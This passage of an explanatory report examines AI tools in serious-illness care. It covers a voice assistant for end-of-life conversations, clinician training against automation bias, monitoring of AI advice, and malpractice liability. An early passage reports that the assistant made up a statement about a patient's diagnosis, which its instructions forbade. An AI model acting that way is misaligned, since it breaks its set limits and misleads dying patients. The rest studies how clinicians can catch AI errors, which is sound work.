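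In one of the first 23 conversations, the assistant made up a statement about the patient's diagnosis, which its instructions forbade, and the team had to stop the conversation. Smit Desai, one of the researchers, called the response "not very nice" in Northeastern Global News' *This AI voice assistant could help critically ill patients in end-of-life care* (2026). In two more of those 23, the assistant kept repeating a question. The researchers traced these faults to the way the system stored the conversation so far, and saw no more in the 32 conversations after they fixed it. But with so few conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9%.

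When some patients began to cry, the assistant said "I completely understand". Clinicians learn not to say this to dying patients, because they haven't had the experience themselves, and to say something like "I can only imagine" instead. A newer and larger model would probably choose its words better, but it still could not sit with the patient afterwards.

The patients were also less ill than the tool's purpose suggests. Thirty-five of the 55 qualified because they were 70 or older, and only 20 because they had a serious illness. All could consent and speak English, and 89% were white. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether anyone's care changed.

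Even when it works, the assistant covers only part of a serious-illness conversation. It asks about values but can't tell Mrs Pryce how ill she is, and what she wants may depend on that. If she said she hoped to visit her daughter abroad next summer, the assistant would acknowledge this and move on. A doctor would know that she may not live until then, and could ask whether her daughter might come now. Her answers are therefore most useful to a clinician who reads them and then goes to see her.

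### What emergency staff want from AI

Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Efficiency and Empathy*, interviewed nine physicians and two nurses from US emergency departments about where AI could help. Most of the requests were for help with tasks surrounding the conversation. Staff wanted software to find earlier conversations, which colleagues record in several places, and to summarise what the patient had already discussed and what was missing. One physician wanted a single button that would collect everything in the chart about the patient's goals.

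They also wanted help writing the note, provided it recorded the patient's choice and the reason for it. "No ventilator" is enough for the next doctor to act on that night, but adding "because she watched her husband die on one" also helps with decisions nobody had foreseen.

Staff disagreed more about help during the conversation. Some liked the idea of software that would listen, with the patient's consent, and suggest questions they could use or ignore. One physician described the panic of being alone at three in the morning with a dying patient and no specialist to call. Others feared that looking at a screen would seem disrespectful, or that patients would feel the questions were "not really sort of coming from the heart".

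None of those interviewed asked for a system that would hold the conversation for them. This is weak evidence about clinicians in general, because there were only 11, they came from large teaching hospitals, and the researchers recruited most of them through colleagues' recommendations. Two also did research on these conversations. Zhao and colleagues conclude that staff could give patients more attention if records took less effort. That is plausible, but a busy department could equally use the time saved to see more patients.

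### Wording bad news

A clinician who dreads a conversation can also ask an LLM what to say. Mrs Pryce's doctor has to tell her daughter that the earlier message was wrong, that the supposed chest infection was a blood clot, and that her mother's heart is failing. An LLM can draft a kind, clear explanation in seconds, perhaps a better one than the doctor would write at the end of a shift.

In a study summarised in the Center to Advance Palliative Care's *AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer*, people with cancer preferred empathic statements written by AI to those written by palliative care physicians, possibly because the AI's language was more positive. If so, this should worry anyone who plans to use AI for bad news, because a positive tone that is pleasant in a single sentence can leave a daughter thinking that her mother will recover.

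People's preference for a message also doesn't show how they would feel if they learned that their own doctor hadn't written it. The patients who used ED GOAL-AI knew they were talking to a machine, and 52 of the 55 rated it completely respectful, so AI need not offend people who have agreed to its use. A condolence that appears to come from a doctor is different, because part of its meaning is that the doctor took the trouble to write it. To measure the effect of disclosure, researchers would have to give people the same message and vary only what they were told about its author, as Gaube and colleagues did with advice on X-rays. They should also ask whether people still trusted the doctor afterwards, since a reader can admire a message and still think less of the person who sent it.

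Until such evidence settles the matter, it is safer to use the chatbot for rehearsal. The doctor can ask it to explain heart failure plainly, or to list the questions a patient's frightened daughter might ask, and then phone her. A doctor who sends out AI-drafted text about a serious illness under their own name should say that AI drafted it and be ready to explain every sentence. Disclosure may reduce the family's goodwill, but a family who found out later would have reason to wonder what else the doctor had not written or read.

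### A test for practice

A hospital can sort these tools by whether they prepare for a meeting between people, support it or replace it. In *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Cheng, 2026), patients who received AI-written summaries in everyday language before seeing a neurosurgeon reported better interactions. Tools can also support the family. The surrogates of critically ill patients often hear too little from clinicians about prognosis and treatment options, and Olszewski, Butler and colleagues (2026) plan to test a tool for them in *Protocol for a randomized trial of a scalable, interactive tool*.

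The same software can support staff's conversation with the family or replace it, depending on what staff do next. Asking who will answer the family's next question helps show which is happening.

| Use of the tool | Effect on the meeting | Who answers the next question |
|---|---|---|
| A voice assistant asks about values, and a doctor reads the answers before coming to the bedside | Prepares | The doctor |
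| The same assistant files the answers, and nobody comes | Replaces | Nobody |
| Software suggests questions during a conversation | Supports | The clinician in the room |
| A family asks to see a predictor's estimate while meeting the team | Supports | The doctor leading the meeting, who must know what the estimate is based on |
| A team uses the estimate to decide on resuscitation before phoning the family | Replaces | Nobody, until the family finds out |
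| A doctor rehearses with a chatbot, then phones | Prepares | The doctor |
| A doctor sends the chatbot's text as a message | Replaces | Whoever next opens the inbox |

An AI estimate of a patient's wishes may be better than nothing when the patient is unconscious and no relative is answering the phone, provided that somebody keeps calling. The harder cases are those in which a meeting was possible and the tool made it easier to skip. If Mrs Pryce is still awake when the voice assistant asks what matters most to her, she may say that she wants to go home, and then ask whether she will. The assistant has to pass that question to a clinician. Before switching it on, the hospital should decide which clinician that will be and how soon they will come.

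## Training clinicians to question AI and to hold hard conversations

The clinician answering Mrs Pryce's question has to decide whether to believe the software's estimate of her prognosis, and then talk to her about dying. Training in how to judge AI advice ranges from lectures on how AI works to exercises with deliberately planted errors and discussions with a supervisor. Training for hard conversations relies on rehearsal. Learners have to do very different things under these methods, and much of the research on them lacks an untrained group for comparison.

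### Courses on how AI works and fails

Physicians in Pakistan had to take a course on LLMs before joining a series of trials run by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues. The 20-hour course covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The registration for that paper's trial, as shown on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, also lists hands-on practice as a requirement.

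*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomised trial of what doctors with this training gained from using an LLM. Sixty physicians entered the trial, which ended in May 2025, and 58 finished. One group could use GPT-4o alongside conventional references, and the other had only the references. Each physician had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes. According to the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar et al., 2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their leading diagnosis and up to three next steps.

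The physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. But physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works. Qazi said these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. A course could teach doctors to look for them, although the pattern comes from a secondary analysis.

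It is unclear how much of the large gain came from the course. In the 2024 US trial, doctors with no such training closed only about 11% of the gap between unassisted doctors and GPT-4. If GPT-4o alone scored about 83% in Pakistan, the gap there was about 40 points, and the trained physicians closed 29 of them, or about 71%. But the Pakistani physicians scored 42.6% without AI and the US doctors 74%, so the Pakistani physicians had far more to gain from the advice. They also used a newer model, GPT-4o. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who saw the AI's answer first closed about 67% of the gap, so a better workflow may achieve as much as a course.

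The Pakistani trial can't show whether the course helped, because every physician in both groups had taken it. The 27.5-point difference is the effect of access to GPT-4o among trained physicians. The later trial, in which trained physicians scored lower when ChatGPT's advice contained seeded errors, has the same limit. Its result doesn't show that the course failed, because untrained physicians might have lost just as much or more. The traffic-light trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also recruited only trained physicians. Qazi's team conclude that the first trial underscores a "critical need for AI education". They may be right, but none of the three trials compared trained physicians with untrained ones.

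In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners*, Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues tested 326 general practitioners and internists from 39 countries before and after a 90-minute online course. Average scores rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share who reached the 80% pass mark rose from 6.4% to 58.6%. But the physicians could use GPT-4 only in the second test, so the gain combines the effects of the course, the chatbot and having taken a similar test before. Only 326 of the 1,665 eligible physicians finished, and they may have been the most motivated.

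The course taught physicians to evaluate AI's output carefully, yet they finished it more confident in its accuracy. That is an improvement only if they had trusted AI too little before, and the researchers did not measure whether they had. Qunaibi and colleagues considered an untrained control group impractical because the course was the main reason people took part. They could have kept that incentive and still had a control group by giving half the physicians the second test, with GPT-4, before the course instead of after it.

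Researchers could measure the effect of training by randomly assigning physicians to take a course before or after the trial. All the physicians would diagnose the same vignettes, recording a first answer before seeing LLM advice, some of it wrong. Researchers could then compare how often each group accepted wrong advice (over-reliance) and rejected correct advice (under-reliance), to see whether trained physicians catch more errors or have just become suspicious of all advice.

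If untrained physicians follow 50% of the wrong advice, the researchers would need at least 130 physicians per group, each seeing three errors, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 40% among trained physicians. A third group could get a ten-minute warning instead of the 20-hour course. If the warning worked as well, using it instead would save a hospital with 100 doctors almost 2,000 hours of their time.

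### Practice with errors and feedback

Telling people that software makes mistakes may not be enough to prevent automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of studies of people working with automated systems, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent it, and that it affects experts as well as novices. Letting people experience the mistakes seems to help more, but perhaps only with the kind of mistake they have experienced.

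*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 engineering students, who supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected.

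In the test that followed, the aid worked for the first nine faults and missed the tenth. Among students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in practice. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22% of the warned group and 18% of the other group overlooked it. The warned group had apparently learned from the first miss what the others had learned in practice. In a hospital, that first miss could harm a patient, which is a good reason to teach the lesson in simulation.

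Practice with missed faults did not protect the students against wrong diagnoses. When the aid finally misdiagnosed a fault, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had instead seen wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no warning. A radiologist who practises only on false marks may therefore get no better at finding cancers that the software leaves unmarked.

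A fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had called up all the information they needed to see that the diagnosis was false. The experiment was small and involved no clinicians, but it suggests that an exercise should cover commission and omission errors separately and make learners explain what the evidence means as well as where they found it.

Feedback probably matters as much as exposure to errors. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants were told the right answer after each question, and within a few rounds they adjusted their reliance on an LLM to match its accuracy. However, they showed no "truth advantage", which suggests they were learning how often the model was right but not which answers to doubt. Clinicians need to learn both, but in ordinary work they may find out the right answer late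 or never. Training exercises can give them this feedback after each decision.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot exercise for second-year medical students who had not yet begun clinical training. After a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, 185 students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26 (29% of those whose accuracy changed). Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so they apparently recognized that it had changed their minds but couldn't tell whether it had helped.

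The pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the lecture reduced the number of students the chatbot misled. Hayden and colleagues describe a working chatbot rather than deliberately planted errors, so a student who happened to get good advice had no error to catch. A teacher could fix this by giving every student some right and some wrong advice and then revealing which was which. The right advice is essential because an exercise made up entirely of errors could teach students to reject everything. Bahner and colleagues cite research in which a single failure sharply reduced people's trust in a machine.

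The teacher should also ask students how confident they are before revealing the answers, because students who find that they were certain and wrong have a reason to check next time. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe a randomised trial by Teng and colleagues with 111 pre-clinical students. LLM help raised the students' confidence, and those who got misleading explanations tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong.

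### Discussing disagreements with a supervisor

Seeded errors take time to prepare, but learners disagree with software every day in ordinary clinical work. Heslin (2026), in *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict*, proposes discussing these disagreements in four stages called SEED (Surface, Explore, Evaluate and Decide). The supervisor first points out the disagreement, then asks what each conclusion is based on, weighs both conclusions against the patient's circumstances and makes sure that a person takes responsibility for the decision.

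In one of Heslin's invented cases, a medical student sees a 52-year-old woman with sharp chest pain that changes with her position and returns when the student presses on her chest. Her ECG is normal and she has no worrying risk factors, so the student wants to send her home with a cardiology appointment. A risk tool in the record system rates her as intermediate risk and recommends admission for repeated troponin tests, which detect damage to the heart muscle. The questions below are shortened from Heslin's, and the answers are one way the discussion could go.

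| Stage | The supervisor asks | The student might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | What led you to your plan, and where does the tool differ? | The pain seems to come from her chest wall. The tool wants to admit her. |
| Explore | What information does the tool use, and what might it be missing? | It has "chest pain" as the reason for her visit, but not what I found when I examined her. |
| Evaluate | What happens if you are wrong, and what would change your mind? | She could have a heart attack at home. A raised troponin would change my mind. |
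| Decide | How would you justify your decision and explain it to the patient? | I would test her troponin here, send her home only if the results are normal, tell her when to come back, and record why I didn't admit her. |

The student was right that the tool didn't have the examination findings, but tenderness doesn't rule out a heart attack. The discussion ends in a plan that neither the student nor the tool had suggested, and a supervisor who simply sided with one of them would have missed it.

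Heslin also suggests asking the AI tool why its recommendation differs. That helps if the tool can show which data it used, but a fluent explanation from an LLM proves little. A learner will usually find out more by checking the tool's inputs against the patient.

Another gap in SEED is that it starts only when the learner and the AI disagree. If a junior doctor and the X-ray software both mistake Mrs Pryce's old scar for pneumonia, there is no disagreement to discuss. A second method, DEFT-AI, covers this situation because the supervisor can start it whenever a learner uses AI. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin introduced it in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2025). They were worried about deskilling, never-skilling and "mis-skilling", in which AI's errors reinforce a learner's bad habits. They cite a study in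 which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong LLM answers to clinical scenarios.

*Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of their article, explains when a supervisor should step in. The cue is any moment when a tool gives a judgement that the user can't trace and has to take on trust. A handout from AAAAI (2026), the US professional society for allergists, sets out the first four steps, and Medical Brief names the fifth:

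1. Diagnosis. The learner thinks aloud about the case and describes which AI tools and prompts they used.
2. Evidence. The supervisor asks for evidence for and against the diagnosis, and how the learner checked the AI's output.
3. Feedback. The learner reflects on what to improve, both in medicine and in using AI.
4. Teaching. The supervisor fills the gaps, for example by showing how to look up the evidence or question the AI's reasoning.
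5. AI recommendation. The supervisor advises the learner on how to use AI from then on.

In Mrs Pryce's case, the second step matters most, because when the supervisor asks what counts against pneumonia, the junior doctor has to mention the swollen calf or admit they didn't look. In the fifth step, they might agree that the doctor will examine every breathless patient's legs before opening the software's answer.

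Medical schools have begun to teach DEFT-AI. The University of California, San Francisco, for example, offers a teaching session called *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI*. But adoption doesn't show whether DEFT-AI works, and Heslin likewise leaves testing SEED to future research.

The closest evidence comes from Xin and colleagues, who followed 372 senior medical students using diagnostic AI under supervision during 12 months of clinical rotations. Students who engaged more with the AI later reported higher AI literacy, which was associated with higher critical thinking scores. But the students rated themselves, and the study had no comparison group that used AI without supervision. More motivated students may have both used the tools more and rated themselves higher. The association was also weaker among students with little experience of AI, whom a supervisor would most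 want to help.

Supervisors don't have time to discuss every piece of advice this way. At five minutes each, 60 discussions a day would take five hours. Heslin expects short exchanges to be enough. A supervisor could choose two cases per shift, one in which the learner and the AI disagreed and one in which they agreed. Nobody would otherwise review the case in which they agreed.

### Rehearsing hard conversations

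Loren Sacks, a heart intensive care doctor at Stanford's children's hospital, told Stanford's Scope blog that most doctors learn to give terrible news by watching a senior colleague or by "being pushed to just do it themselves". Clinicians at Stanford have developed a virtual reality simulation so that doctors can make their first mistakes with an avatar.

The blog's writer, an editor with no medical training, tried it and had to tell a father that it was time to disconnect the artificial heart pump keeping his son alive. The screen showed suggestions, such as asking the father how he thought his child was doing. The father slumped in his chair, cried, then paced and demanded to know why the doctors couldn't try something else. Even with the prompts, the writer kept repeating stock phrases and put up "a wall of 'professionalism'". The writer also didn't say sorry, unsure whether a doctor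 was allowed to, but Sacks said afterwards that it would have been fine.

One editor's account suggests why a printed guide isn't enough. The right words were on the screen, but the hard part was saying them while the father wept. A single account can't show that the simulation makes doctors better at these conversations. The correction about apologising came from Sacks, not the software, so a hospital that buys such a program should still plan for a person to lead the debriefing.

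Actors, avatars and LLMs suit different parts of the training. An actor can react to a trainee's tone or silence and describe afterwards how a sentence felt. An avatar can repeat the same scene for every trainee, so their performances are easier to compare. An LLM can play a frightened daughter at any hour and answer unscripted questions, much as LLMs supplied the patients' answers in the Spanish study of simulated consultations. But a hospital shouldn't let an LLM grade empathy until it has compared the grades with those of patients or experienced clinicians, because the LLM might well give a trainee full marks for saying "I completely understand", the phrase the voice assistant used with crying patients.

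The person playing the relative can also test whether the trainee was understood. David Magnus, whose Stanford team studies how doctors and patients misread each other, told the blog that miscommunication can happen even when a physician seems to be doing well. Terms such as "treatable" and "comfort care" often mean different things to doctors and patients. A father who hears that his son's infection is treatable may conclude his son will live. After the scene, the actor can write down what the father believes, and the trainee can compare it with what they meant.

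To find out whether rehearsal improves skill, researchers need raters to score recordings of trained and untrained clinicians without knowing who was trained. Better scores with an actor would not show that real patients benefit. Training also may not lead clinicians to start these conversations. In the Pennsylvania trial of mortality predictions, all the clinicians had trained with a conversation guide, yet they seldom recorded a serious-illness conversation before the prompts began. In an earlier trial, however, cancer patients whose clinicians had a structured guide were less anxious and depressed, so better conversations can help patients when clinicians hold them.

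A trial with real patients would have to be large. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of conversations that explore the patient's priorities would again take about 385 conversations per group, and more because one clinician's conversations resemble each other. With four recordings per clinician and an assumed correlation of 0.2 between them, the number becomes

385 × (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 616,

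or 154 clinicians in each group. Few hospitals have that many trainees, so several would need to run the trial together. They should also count how many conversations each group starts, since a skilled clinician who avoids the subject helps nobody.

### A session that combines the two skills

In the proposed session below, a trainee receives a wrong prognosis stated with confidence, has to find out what is wrong with it, and then speaks to the patient's daughter without reading the score aloud. Researchers have tested seeded errors, feedback and simulated conversations separately, but SEED's questions are untested and no trial has examined the combination.

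A prognosis is harder to seed with an error than a diagnosis. If a model gives a patient an 85% chance of dying within six months and she lives for two years, the model may still have been right, because 15 in 100 such patients should survive. The error therefore has to lie in the information behind the score, where a careful trainee can find it. The session uses three invented records, in random order:

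- Too high. The tool gives Mrs Pryce an 85% chance of dying within six months and labels this "high confidence". It has counted cancer that has spread to her liver, but that entry comes from a scan request, and the scan was clear. Without the entry, the tool's estimate would be 35%.
- Too low. The tool gives a man with severe lung disease a 4% chance and does not flag him. It has no data on his three recent admissions to another hospital, which a letter in his record describes.
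- Sound. The tool gives a woman with advanced kidney disease a 60% chance, and everything in her record supports it.

The second record covers omission errors, and practice on the first would probably not prepare a trainee for them. The third shows whether the trainee can accept a worrying score that is well founded. Mrs Pryce's corrected risk is still high enough to call for a conversation, so finding the error does not excuse trainees from having one.

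| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | The facilitator explains the exercise and says that the tool is sometimes wrong, but not how often. |
| 5–15 | The trainee reads the three records and writes down an estimate and a level of confidence for each patient. |
| 15–25 | The scores appear. The trainee accepts, changes or rejects each one and points to the evidence in the record. |
| 25–35 | The facilitator reveals the errors and goes through one record with the SEED questions. |
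| 35–47 | The trainee talks to an actor playing Mrs Pryce's daughter. |
| 47–62 | The trainee, the actor and the facilitator discuss the conversation. |
| 62–70 | The trainee repeats the hardest two or three minutes, and the actor says what changed. |

The facilitator reveals the errors before the conversation so that a trainee who missed them doesn't spend 12 minutes giving the daughter false information. This also separates the score for finding the errors from the score for the conversation. Otherwise, a trainee who was kind and clear but gave the wrong prognosis would be hard to score.

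In the scene, Mrs Pryce is asleep and has agreed that the doctors may talk to her daughter, who has just flown in. The actor playing the daughter is told to cry when she grasps that her mother may die soon, and to ask at some point whether "the computer" has said how long her mother has. The trainee shouldn't quote the 85%, which is wrong, or recite the 35% as if it settled the matter, but it would be dishonest to deny that the tool exists. A good answer might be that a program marked her mother as very ill, that some of its information was wrong, and that the doctors are still worried she could die within months. If the daughter wants odds, the trainee can give a rough range and explain how uncertain it is.

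The facilitator can choose from these questions in the debriefing:

- How sure were you before you saw the score, and how sure were you afterwards?
- What did you check first, and what would you have checked if the score had agreed with you?
- Which of the three scores would have done most harm if you had accepted it?
- When the daughter cried, what did you want to do, and what did you do?
- To the actor: what do you now believe will happen to your mother?
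- What did you learn about Mrs Pryce that the tool could not have known?

The facilitator scores each item from 0 to 2, using 1 for anything in between.

| Skill | Item | 0 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Own estimate | Waits for the score | Gives an estimate with reasons |
| Checking | Score that is too high | Accepts it | Finds the false cancer entry |
| Checking | Score that is too low | Accepts it | Finds the missing admissions |
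| Checking | Sound score | Rejects it without evidence | Accepts it after checking |
| Conversation | Opening | Starts with the prognosis | Asks what the daughter knows and wants to know |
| Conversation | Prognosis | Reads out a score or avoids the subject | Says plainly that her mother may die soon, and what is uncertain |
| Conversation | Emotion | Carries on with information | Stops, acknowledges it and gives her time |
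| Conversation | Values | Doesn't ask | Finds out what matters most to Mrs Pryce |
| Conversation | Question about the computer | Hides the tool or defers to it | Explains honestly what it did and what the doctors think |
| Conversation | Ending | Leaves without a plan | Agrees who will talk to Mrs Pryce, and when |

The maximum score is 8 for checking and 12 for conversation. The hospital shouldn't add the two scores together, because a trainee with 8 and 4 needs different help from one with 2 and 10, even though both total 12. A second person should score some of the recordings independently. If the two scorers often disagree about "acknowledges it", the wording should be revised before anyone uses the score to judge a trainee.

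Running the whole session individually for 20 trainees would take a facilitator more than 23 hours. The first 35 minutes also work in groups of five, provided everyone writes down their own answers before the discussion. That cuts the total to 14 hours, and the actor only has to attend the second half.

A hospital can find out whether the session works without denying it to anyone. It can train a randomly chosen half of its trainees in the first month and the rest in the fourth. In the third month, all of them would check three new records with different errors and talk to an actor they hadn't met, and scorers who didn't know who had been trained would assess both tasks. A trial with twenty trainees would detect only a large difference, so hospitals that use the same records and scoring sheet should pool their results.

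## Monitoring use and assigning responsibility

A trainee who finds a false cancer entry in a simulation may still accept one at the end of a night shift. A hospital therefore has to keep measuring how staff use a tool after introducing it. Records of that use also matter when a patient comes to harm, because lawyers will ask what the tool recommended, how the clinician responded and what the hospital knew about earlier errors.

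### What to record

For each recommendation, the software should store the advice, whether the clinician opened it, the clinician's first answer if the tool asks for one, and the final decision. It should also store the tool's version, because an update can change the error rate. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, advises organisations to keep comprehensive records of which tools and versions they were using at any time.

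From these records and a few extra checks, a hospital can follow five measures. Each has an obvious reading that may be wrong.

| Measure | Tempting reading | Other explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few overrides | The tool is good | Staff accept advice without looking | A random sample of accepted advice |
| Short time before acceptance | Nobody checked | The doctor had already reached the same answer | Whether staff opened the scan or blood result first |
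| High accuracy in a reviewed sample | Staff supervise the tool well | The tool is usually right, so accepting everything would score as well | Accuracy on cases with wrong advice, counted separately |
| Stable scores in unaided tests | Skills are safe | Staff try harder in a test or remember the cases | New cases each time, and some observed live work |
| Many recorded conversations | Patients had the talks they were due | Staff filled in a template after two hurried questions | What patients and relatives say about the talk |

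A long pause before a doctor accepts AI advice is no more reliable than a short one as a sign of whether the doctor checked it. The doctor may have been on the phone, or may have looked at the advice without checking it against the chart, as the physicians in the mock intensive care ward did.

The conversation count also depends on which patients the hospital considers due for one. If it counts only those a mortality model flagged, it will miss the unflagged patients, who accounted for 44% of deaths in the Pennsylvania trial. It should also review every patient who died, checking whether anyone had discussed their wishes and how long before death. For patients who could not decide for themselves, it should check when someone first spoke to the family. Mrs Pryce's record would show a message to her daughter on the second day, but her daughter would say that nobody had called.

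None of these measures works well as a target. If managers demand a 5% override rate, staff can reach it by rejecting good advice.

### What a 98% acceptance rate can hide

Suppose the X-ray software at Mrs Pryce's hospital makes 1,000 recommendations in a month, of which 40 (4%) are wrong. Doctors accept 980 (98%) and override 20. Even if every override rejected a wrong recommendation, the doctors must have accepted at least

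40 − 20 = 20

wrong ones. At the other extreme, all 20 overrides rejected right advice and the doctors accepted all 40 wrong recommendations.

| | Every override justified | No override justified |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 | 40 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 | 20 |
| Right final decisions out of 1,000 | 980 | 940 |

The first column is based on the assumption that doctors who rejected a wrong recommendation then chose the right answer. Accepting every recommendation would have given 960 right decisions, so doctors with a 98% acceptance rate may be improving on the software's results or making them worse.

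The log can't narrow this range. A real hospital wouldn't even know that 40 recommendations were wrong, because nobody notices the errors that doctors accept. Somebody has to review cases. Going through all 20 overrides is quick and shows how many were justified, but to find the accepted errors the hospital needs a random sample of accepted recommendations. If reviewers find nine wrong ones among 300, the estimate for the month is

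980 × 9 ÷ 300 ≈ 29,

with a margin of error of about 16 either way. One month's sample is therefore too small to say much. If the hospital reviews 300 a month for six months and finds errors at the same rate, the margin for the monthly average shrinks to about six.

Reviewers can be misled by the same wrong advice as the doctors, so they should reach their own judgement from the record, later scans and the patient's progress before they see what the software recommended. The sample should also include X-rays on which the software marked nothing, or the hospital will never count omission errors. Reviewers can look separately at high-risk cases, such as patients who came back within a week, but adding these to the random sample would make the error rate look too high.

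Regular sampling also detects slow changes. Sánchez points out that clinicians can recognise a recommendation that plainly contradicts what they see at the bedside, but in routine use they can miss a gradual loss of accuracy across many patients.

### Who answers for an error

In England, the law on clinical negligence still rests on two court judgments, *Bolam* and *Bolitho*. Broadly, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way, provided that their view is logically defensible. NHS Resolution says that no case law has yet clarified how this test applies to care involving AI. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on harm caused by AI. The law firm Clyde & Co's commentary, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), concludes that *Bolam* still applies and that NHS trusts using AI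 have a non-delegable duty of care, which means they remain responsible for a patient's care even if they hand part of the work to someone else.

NHS Resolution expects patients to claim against the NHS organisation far more often than against the developer. Its schemes cover staff who use AI to treat NHS patients in the course of their employment, even if the hospital hasn't approved the tool. A junior doctor is therefore unlikely to pay the damages personally, but may still have to defend the decision. The schemes do not cover the defence of criminal charges for gross negligence.

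NHS Resolution lists questions that a claim could raise about the clinician:

- Did they rely on the AI appropriately, or fail to apply their own judgement?
- Did they use it in line with guidance, training and regulatory approval?
- Did they disregard any known limitation of the system?

The hospital's own monitoring is relevant to the last question. If reviewers have found that the X-ray software often labels old scars as pneumonia and the hospital hasn't told its doctors, the hospital can hardly blame the doctor who believed the label on Mrs Pryce's scan.

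Suppliers are harder to hold responsible. A manufacturer may be liable when a product fails, but the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims, argues that the law does not clearly define AI systems as products. Clinicians then risk absorbing all the legal responsibility for a defective system, according to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) call such clinicians "liability sinks" in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*. Their team ran simulated consultations with NHS clinicians and actors playing patients, and both groups agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. This finding reflects the participants' expectations and does not show how courts would decide. The Medical Protection Society's charitable foundation paid for the project.

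US doctors have a similar complaint. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended. It wants to hold developers responsible, along with hospitals that make staff use a particular product. The AMA speaks for doctors, but its argument is strong when a recommendation rests on missing or outdated data that the doctor can't see. Its proposal would be harder to defend when the doctor could have checked the advice by examining the patient.

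A hospital can settle some of this in its contract before anyone is harmed. NHS Resolution recommends requiring the manufacturer to hold enough indemnity cover and giving the hospital a clear way to recover its costs. A hospital that signs a licence like the one in Alabama should at least know that it is accepting the risk.

### Following wrong advice or rejecting right advice

A doctor who follows wrong AI advice may have to explain why they didn't use their own judgement. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that it is harder for a doctor who rejected correct advice to explain why they ignored a warning.

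Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged invented lawsuits, including one in which a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the same researchers later gave 282 people a version of this case and varied how the radiologist had worked. The table combines the two studies. The counts for the second come from its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*.

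| Study | What the jurors read about the missed bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| First | No AI | about 56% |
| First | The AI missed it too | 50% |
| First | The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often it wrongly clears a scan | about 33% |
| First | The AI found it | 72.9% |
| Second | The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result | 74.7% (106 of 142) |
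| Second | The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the result | 52.9% (74 of 140) |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every row, but jurors were much harsher when the AI had been right. The radiologist gained little protection when the AI agreed with them. If the first study divided its participants evenly, each version had about 260, and the gap between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance.

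Jurors became more lenient when they learned how often the AI made mistakes, so a hospital that measures its tool's error rate may also help its doctors defend themselves. Jurors were also more lenient when the doctor had read the scan twice, though the experiment can't separate the effect of a second look from the effect of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. Either way, asking for the doctor's own answer first, as Mrs Pryce's hospital does with its diagnostic LLM, may offer some legal protection. But it could also hurt a doctor whose first answer was right and who changed it on the AI's advice, because the log would prove it. Neither study tested how jurors would react to that.

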